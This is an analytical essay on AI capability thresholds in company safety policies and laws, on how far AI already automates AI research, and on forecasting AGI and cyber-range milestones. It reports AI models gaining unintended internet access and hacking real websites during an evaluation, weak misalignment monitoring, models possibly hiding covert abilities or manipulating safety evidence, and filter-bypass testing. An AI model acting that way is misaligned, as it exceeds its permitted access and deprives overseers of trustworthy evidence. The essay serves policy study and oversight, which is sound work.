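Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Soares and Yudkowsky work, objected in 2025 that company frameworks imply unjustified confidence. A threshold protects people only if the developer knows roughly where the danger begins, notices when a model gets there and has a safeguard that works. Anthropic's record gives reasons to doubt that developers can meet these conditions. It abandoned its sixfold margin because it couldn't estimate such a margin, and its biology tests gave ambiguous results.

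An if-then commitment is also of little use if the safeguards it requires fail and nobody notices. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers, the filters that guard against chemical and biological misuse, had a gap that the company failed to notice for eleven months. It then revised its earlier assessment of that risk.

A defender of thresholds can reply that Anthropic responded to ambiguity by adding safeguards, as a cautious developer should when it doesn't trust a test. That works as long as the safeguards are a reasonable burden, as the ASL-3 protections were for Anthropic, which turned them on without being sure it needed them. Stopping development for a year on suspicion alone would be much harder, and MIRI's objection is most serious for precautions of that kind.

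Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI but wrote in a personal capacity, focused on the promise to pause. They worried that without it Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger because it required a sacrifice from Anthropic. They doubted that Anthropic would get the same reaction by reporting a high risk while defending the release.

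They also pointed out that the old promise was weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could have forced a very expensive pause. On balance, Williams and Freund preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken.

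Events since then have addressed some of their concerns. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (essay quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that the company had recently held back some releases because its filters against misuse were not good enough. It had also limited its staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring.

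Anthropic has paused without a binding promise to do so, which is more than some critics expected. But Amodei tied the training delay to a general wish for higher standards, not to any threshold in the policy. Outsiders could not have predicted the delay, and they will have no clear way to tell whether the company resumes too early.

Williams and Freund also complained that Anthropic would be grading its own work. In version 3, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it sets and assesses itself. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. The goal is specific enough to check, which is an improvement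 on a vague promise, but Anthropic both designed the comparison and judged the result.

Version 3 also requires a risk report every three to six months, covering the company's most capable internal models as well as its public ones. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a chapter on each row of the policy's table. It rates all four risks as low or very low, with substantial uncertainty about new biological and chemical weapons. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

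In October 2026 METR published a review of the August report's section on misalignment. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

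Anthropic had already acknowledged several of these problems. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes sections on the possibilities that models have stronger covert abilities than the company believes and that dangerous traits change suddenly as models grow. The policy also allows a safety case to rest mostly on a model's limited capabilities while the risk is only just plausible.

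But that kind of argument stops holding as models improve, and Anthropic may not be able to tell when it has. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the August report on an internal model known as Model 2. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer showed increases in capability. Its monitoring has also missed problems. Mowshowitz notes that one evaluation gave Anthropic's models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

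### How laws combine generality with specific harms

The European Union's AI Act chooses which models to regulate mostly by generality and size. It defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

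For a typical language model, a rough estimate of the training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁵. Doubling the number of parameters would raise the total to 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. A developer can still argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it on grounds such as benchmark results or the number of users.

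This part of the Act works like a single-threshold approach with a much lower bar than AGI, since a model that crosses one general line becomes subject to a whole set of duties. The line is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the computation before training begins, but it is a crude measure of danger. The rules would cover a large general model that is poor at everything dangerous, but not a protein-design model that is good at one dangerous thing, however large, because that model isn't general.

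Developers can sign the code of practice to show that they comply. Every signatory has to assess these models for four separate dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks and define levels of risk at least partly by what a model can do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed in 2025. For the European market, OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation and Anthropic has to assess hacking, even if their own policies leave these risks out.

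California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also begins with generality and size. It covers models designed for general use whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It then defines a catastrophic risk by its result. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and it has to happen in one of these ways:

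- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- the model evades the control of its developer or user

The bar for harm is far lower than in the companies' policies, but the list is narrower in one respect, because the cyberattack clause applies when the model acts without meaningful oversight. If a criminal gang directed every step of an attack using the model, the clause might not apply, although OpenAI's cyber category would. The list does not include persuasion.

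California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they define and assess capability thresholds, but it sets no thresholds itself. The state can punish a company for breaking its own rules but has little say over how strict those rules are. Anthropic says it addresses legal requirements in separate documents where a law defines catastrophic risk differently from its policy, so a company can end up with one list of risks for regulators and another for its own strategy.

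New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by weapons of the same four kinds or by an AI model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which relies on published plans and reports. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

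Lawmakers in all three places use a general measure to decide who is covered and a list to describe what could go wrong. This combination makes sense because a limit based on computing power is a simple way to spare small companies from expensive tests, and a list of harms gives the remaining companies something definite to look for. The weakness is in deciding how capable a model has to be before a developer must hold it back. The laws leave most of that decision to developers, whereas the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have Congress set the threshold itself.

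*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that goes beyond current law, covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and the overall pace of AI development. Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a proposal to slow development with capability thresholds. A developer could not train or release a model that passed one unless its safety and security had improved to match. Johnson describes an alternative, a limit on the computing power that companies can use for AI research, but Amodei prefers the thresholds because they give developers a reason to build safer technology.

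Such a law would address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause, because its American rivals would have to stop at the same points. It might not satisfy people who distrust the company's motives. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticised an earlier draft bill leaked from Anthropic because it would have overridden so much state law that passing no bill might have been as good.

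Even under a law of this kind, it would be hard to know when a model has crossed a threshold. Amodei suggests that a federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause is warranted. Its staff would face the same problem that Anthropic had with biology, where models passed the quick tests and the slower tests finished after the next model was out. They would need legal authority to act on a suspicion and a rule about how strong it has to be.

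## Automated AI research as the capability that could bring the rest

Automated AI research, meaning AI doing the work of the researchers and engineers who build AI, is one ability on the lists that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use, alongside dangers such as biological weapons. But Anthropic warns that a company that automated AI research could make every other danger on the list develop much faster. Someone who favours a single threshold could therefore accept the list and still argue that this one ability matters far more than the rest.

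The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- AI can automate AI research early, before it can do most other skilled work.
- Automation makes AI progress much faster.
- Faster progress strengthens every dangerous ability on the list.
- A developer can therefore use one threshold, for automated AI research, in place of all the others.

Automated AI research has an advantage over AGI as a threshold, because a model doesn't need musical judgement or a good memory for faces to speed up research. A developer can also look for the effects within its own company.

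### How much AI research is already automated

AI research is a good candidate for early automation because much of it is writing code and running experiments on computers. Anthropic's threshold also covers research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company tests only for AI research, which it thinks suits models' current strengths and is easier to assess.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much of their research AI performs. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" about 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other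 documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the tasks on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. None of the work reached level 5, but AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of it.

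The figure is useful mainly for showing the direction of change. Anthropic's own model did the rating, and a share of the work may not produce an equal share of the progress. The jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent may also exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved. If many kinds of task were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement would have raised them all to level 4 at about the same time.

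Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The intern can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

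Those judgements may be the hardest part to automate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering (such as writing code and overseeing training) and research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest tests of abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were still improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker at work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

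One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. Nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. The first premise therefore looks strong for engineering and much weaker for deciding what to work on.

### Anthropic's definition and the 81-fold example

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed in either of two cases. One is that its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.

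The second case is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that probably relate to automation. Anthropic would have to observe or expect its models' aggregate capabilities to improve at double the rate of two benchmarks:

- the rate it would expect without significant help from AI
- the fastest rate it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models

The doubling must also plausibly be due in substantial part to automating research or engineering, rather than to extra staff, computing power or general productivity. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

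Anthropic explains "double the rate" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before, and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold "effective scale-up", because the result is the same as using nine times as much computing power with the old algorithms. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years of progress into one, for a scale-up of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

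Better algorithms would have to supply most of the difference. If computing power still grew only threefold in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to reach an 81-fold gain (3 × 27). That is three normal years of progress in algorithms (3 × 3 × 3). Anthropic warns that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, compared progress only with the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Suppose chip shortages would have cut the yearly scale-up from 9-fold to 3-fold, but AI tools kept it at 9-fold. A 9-fold increase is two successive 3-fold increases, so AI would have doubled the rate. This could have crossed the threshold under the April version, but it does not under the July version because progress is no faster than before.

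Anthropic's reason is that progress in such a case might continue at the same speed, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. That makes sense for predicting runaway acceleration. But a company could now depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold, if something else slowed the research down. Its models would have just as many opportunities to sabotage that research, so the separate misalignment threshold would have to cover that risk.

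Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One difficulty is that the second case depends on a single measure of general capability. To say that progress has doubled, a company needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress, but indexes built from benchmark scores have no natural unit. The threshold that a separate-capabilities policy relies on most therefore has the same measurement problem as AGI.

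### How much extra labour would double progress

If AI made researchers twice as productive, progress would not double, because it also depends on computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model to estimate how much more productive researchers would have to be for progress to double.

In this model, progress in algorithms depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If L is the amount by which labour has multiplied while computing power for experiments stays on its old path, algorithms improve faster by a factor of

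speed-up = Lᵃ

where a is between 0 and 1 and measures how much labour matters compared with experiments. Cotra gives them equal weight, so a is 1/2 and the labour required is the square of the speed-up. In Anthropic's example, algorithms must improve at three times the old rate, which takes nine times as much labour. The answer changes greatly if experiments matter more:

| Weight on labour (a) | Labour needed to triple progress in algorithms |
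|---|---|
| 2/3 | about 5 times |
| 1/2 | 9 times |
| 1/3 | 27 times |
| 1/4 | 81 times |

Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of about four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because new ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's much higher estimate, made in discussing Claude Mythos Preview, that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had seen, or about 40-fold. The post argues that about fivefold would be enough. In Cotra's model, these two estimates would correspond to weights of about 0.3 and 0.7, so much of the dispute may be about how far good researchers can make up for limited experiments.

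The model also assumes that more labour always helps. If two inputs are needed in fixed proportions, the scarcer one limits output. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated in a forum post how much AI had helped Anthropic's researchers. A commenter pointed out that if researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every project needs both, even instant coding could only double their output. Similarly, an AI can write the code for a training run in minutes, but the run may still take weeks. For this kind of reason, OpenAI expects its overall progress to lag behind its measures of research activity.

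Staff reports don't establish how much more productive staff have become. Cotra notes that Anthropic employees informally put the gain from their internal models at about 12-fold, close to the model's answer. But METR (2026) had found in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence because its sample was small and because of how it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR added that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before fully automating it.

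### Whether progress has already doubled

In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up of just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

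METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on whether automation has sped up AI progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

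The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Calculation | Speed of progress since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change in pace, but that explanation fails once the unreleased models are included.

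A doubling would not by itself show that automation caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the growth rate of Epoch's index nearly doubled in April 2024, when AI was doing much less of the research. That acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period begins at about the same time, so the newer speed-up is in addition to the earlier one.

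METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent change. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. This guess affects whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would have contributed 0.8 of the increase, so the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, and double that is 2.4. On METR's central figures, Anthropic would have doubled its earlier rate but fallen a little short of doubling the rate it could have expected without AI.

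Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reads the evidence differently and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This disagreement matters because only a model that crosses the full threshold triggers Anthropic's promises to delay development, or automatically requires outside review if its risk report is heavily redacted. For other models, Anthropic has to arrange a review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one.

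Outsiders can't resolve it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public having to trust METR on the most important conclusions about a threshold that is already hard to define.

### Whether the acceleration will continue

Even a real doubling need not lead to another, though Cotra argues that each improvement in AI could speed up the next, so that simply extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The evidence surprised some careful forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

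Others expect a slower process. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. OpenAI's caution about bottlenecks also suggests a slower process, as does METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But researchers also told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

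Erdil's view counts strongly against a plan that assumes a rapid explosion, but it gives little reason not to watch for one. A one-in-five chance within a little over two years would justify expensive preparations for almost any other disaster of that size.

### Whether faster progress would reach every danger

Faster AI research should carry over to hacking more easily than to anything else on the list. Programming skill helps with both, and a model can practise attacks on a computer and learn within minutes whether they worked. Automated researchers could design the exercises, run them and train the next model on the results.

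Biology is a harder case because some of the necessary data come from laboratories. GPT-6 Astra improved greatly at hacking but not at all on the virus-shell test. More efficient algorithms might extract more from existing measurements, and a better model might choose more useful experiments, but neither would make cells grow faster. A developer could therefore double its progress on an index made up mostly of coding, mathematics and written questions while its models' ability to design new pathogens improved much more slowly.

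Developing persuasion also requires evidence from outside the computer, since people have to read the arguments and report whether they changed their minds. A company with millions of users could collect this evidence quickly, but automating its researchers would not be enough to produce it. METR says the link between its benchmark results and broader real-world capability is uncertain.

Loss of control differs from the other risks because automating research can increase it directly, even before models become more capable. An AI that does much of a company's research can influence its successor's training and may also produce much of the evidence the company uses to judge whether its models are safe. Anthropic says that, at this stage, risk assessments should consider whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence. This is a good reason to treat automated AI research as a special danger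 even if progress never accelerates dramatically.

### Why the other thresholds are still necessary

The premises support using automated AI research as an early warning better than they support using it as the only threshold. A single threshold would be enough only if a model had to cross it before becoming dangerous in any other way. In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity but below High in AI self-improvement. If OpenAI had tied all its precautions to self-improvement, it would have had no reason under that policy to restrict Astra's hacking. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking skill. Four months later, Anthropic reported that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research.

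A defender could reply that OpenAI set the threshold for self-improvement too high. Three days after releasing Astra, the company announced that it had reached its research-intern goal, which sounds close to the mid-career engineering assistant in OpenAI's definition of High. A lower threshold would have covered Astra. But a threshold low enough for models to reach before they pose any other danger might also cover ordinary programming assistants, and the developer would then need further tests to decide which precautions each one required.

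Automated research can change how a developer uses its other thresholds. Suppose a developer expects its models to reach a dangerous biological capability in 18 months and needs 12 months to prepare the safeguards, which leaves six months to spare. If the pace of progress toward that capability doubles, it arrives in nine months and the safeguards are three months late. A developer that sees its research speeding up should start preparing sooner, test more often and leave a wider margin below each threshold, including for dangerous capabilities on which its current models still score low.

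## Forecasting one arrival date or many

A developer that wants its safeguards ready before a model crosses a threshold has to estimate when that will happen. To do so, it needs to forecast an event that people can later agree has or hasn't happened. The forecast should also matter to a decision, so that someone would act differently if the date were 2027 instead of 2032.

Which date to use from a forecast depends on the decision. A forecast covers a range of possible dates, and most people quote the median, the date by which the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. Suppose each month of facing a dangerous ability without safeguards is nine times as bad for a developer as each month of having them too early. The developer should then have the safeguards ready by the date at which the ability has a 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent, chance of having arrived. If it aimed for the median,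 it would be late half the time.

It is hard to find milestones that matter and are easy to verify. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, prompted an exchange about this in the comments on its forum version. One commenter did not know how anyone would establish that "AI could take over from humanity", and expected people to disagree about it for years. The person who replied agreed that such milestones were vague but saw no crisp, verifiable alternatives.

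### How wording moves the date

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047. For machines that could fully automate every occupation, the median answer was 2116. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the two dates should be nearly the same, yet they were 69 years apart.

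Several differences between the questions could have contributed to the gap. Separate groups of researchers answered them, so nobody had to reconcile the two dates. The people asked about occupations first gave dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated, so they had a hard case in mind. The phrase "every task" is abstract and may have made people think of tasks AI was already getting better at. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The survey can't show how much each difference mattered.

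The dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the size of the wording effect is still instructive. The median for tasks had moved 13 years closer in the year since a similar survey in 2022, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, but the change of wording made over five times as much difference.

Individual experts' dates are hard to compare for the same reason. Ord's example of someone with long timelines is Ege Erdil, whose median for the "full automation of remote work" was then 2045. People with short timelines expect a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" much sooner, but that is a different event, since AI systems could be doing brilliant science before AI had taken over every remote job. The meaning of "long" has also changed. Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines meant something like 10 to 20 years.

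### What the public AGI questions ask

The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) requires one system to pass four tests: a fairly easy Turing test, in which it must seem human in conversation; a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns; the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam; and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, show expert knowledge in many fields, program well, and direct a robot in assembling a complicated model car.

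Under both rules a system has to pass every test, so the date of "general AI" is the date of the last pass. If a system passes the tests at times T₁ to Tₙ, the question asks for

max(T₁, …, Tₙ)

A developer worried about several separate dangers needs the earliest of their arrival dates, min(T₁, …, Tₙ). Even an accurate AGI date can therefore be far too late for planning safeguards.

The weaker question shows how much a forecast can depend on the last remaining test. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that AI had met three of the four requirements and that only the Atari game remained. The forecast of general AI then depended largely on a video game from 1984. Even the three passes are debatable, because Mollick credited them to three different models and the rule requires a single system. The rule also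 allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, a limit outsiders can't check for most leading models.

Metaculus still listed both questions as open in the second half of 2026. In early November, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) was still collecting news that bore on the weaker one. The medians had moved by very different amounts in about a year:

| Forecast | Late October 2025 | Second half of 2026 |
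|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | October 2027 | September 2027 |
| General AI | June 2033 | November 2030 |
| From weakly general AI to superintelligence | 32.8 months | 28.1 months |

Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, so these figures seem to put superintelligence ten months before general AI. They aren't necessarily contradictory, because different people answered each question and medians can't simply be added. A superintelligent system might also arrive before one that can assemble a model car. But a planner who took the word "general" at face value would get the order of events wrong.

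Some forecasters doubt that passing even the stronger tests would show that a system is AGI. In a small Manifold betting market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76 percent chance that the market's creator would decide that the system that passes them isn't AGI.

The betting site Polymarket asks whether OpenAI will announce before 2027 that it has achieved AGI, which avoids the need for a test. Under the rule reproduced in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, official information from OpenAI comes first, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* showed a 12 percent chance in June 2026 and noted that the rule had no method for resolving conflicts between sources.

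Brockman's remarks about GPT-6 Astra in September created such a conflict. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) took them at face value. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes his reply when someone asked whether this was a formal declaration: he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that if traders dispute a result, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it, and voters on the losing side forfeit money. At the rival site Kalshi, an employee decides. Either method can settle a bet, but a safety team would learn only how people had interpreted a remark.

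### Time horizons, one kind of work at a time

Forecasters can also use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the tasks first used to measure it, which covered software and research and took people from one second to 16 hours. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Forecasters can extend this trend to estimate when models will complete tasks that take people a week, without deciding whether those models are generally intelligent.

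METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a "two-hour task" is one that would take two hours for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An experienced member of the team might need much less time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do all two-hour intellectual work, because most of the tasks used to measure it involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

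AI abilities can improve at the same rate and still cross a threshold years apart. When METR compared other domains in 2025, it found similar exponential trends at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for one kind of work is 100 times shorter than for another, the weaker area needs about 6.6 doublings to reach the stronger one's current level. That takes about 27 months if horizons double every four months, and almost four years if they double every seven.

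The required reliability also changes the date. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises figures that METR published in May 2026 for the best public models of February and March:

| | Public models | Companies' internal models |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds half the time | about 12 hours (range 5 to 61) | probably 16 hours or more |
| Succeeds 80 percent of the time | about 1.5 hours | probably 3 to 4 hours |

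For public models, the 50 percent horizon is eight times the 80 percent horizon, or three doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, a forecaster who requires 80 percent success will therefore give a date about a year later than one who accepts 50 percent. The right standard depends on the danger. An attacker who can easily try again may accept a model that fails half the time, while a company replacing its staff would not.

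These figures predate GPT-6 Astra, and METR has been running out of tasks that are hard enough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update with longer tasks, acknowledged that the newest models failed at relatively few of them. By the May report, reviewers had judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. The range of 5 to 61 hours spans more than a year of progress, so forecasters don't know precisely where the trend is now, let alone where it will be in 2028.

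The trend could also change. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used such a large share of developers' computing power that they could no longer scale it up as quickly.

A single index can produce the same kind of forecast. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch's capabilities index, converted a model's general capability score C into a time horizon in minutes:

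time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The best models' scores were rising by 0.55 a year, which multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 each year (e^(3.69 × 0.55)). Extending the trend to October 2028 gave a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The forecast has been reasonably accurate so far. The formula gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of about three hours. At 7.6 times a year, that would grow to about ten hours by mid-March 2026, close to METR's estimate of 12. This is good evidence that one number can predict progress on software tasks, which resemble many of the benchmarks in the index. But Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model, and say they used one for simplicity.

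### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. The model starts with some access to the network and has to carry out a series of linked attacks without human help. Observers can agree on whether it reached the goal, and success clearly matters for security, so a model completing a range is a better event to forecast than the arrival of AGI under most definitions.

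In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. As of May, no model had completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial equipment, so a model might complete Cooling Tower without learning anything new about such equipment.

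AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a large organisation's network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the design went through a security review and that the builders planted no route to compromise, so a model had to find one they had not intended. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never had. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 completed runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

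The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was trying to stop them, and a setup error gave them a head start. The result therefore doesn't show when a member of the public could use the released version to break into a well-defended company. A forecaster interested in that event would need to choose a later date or use a test with active defenders.

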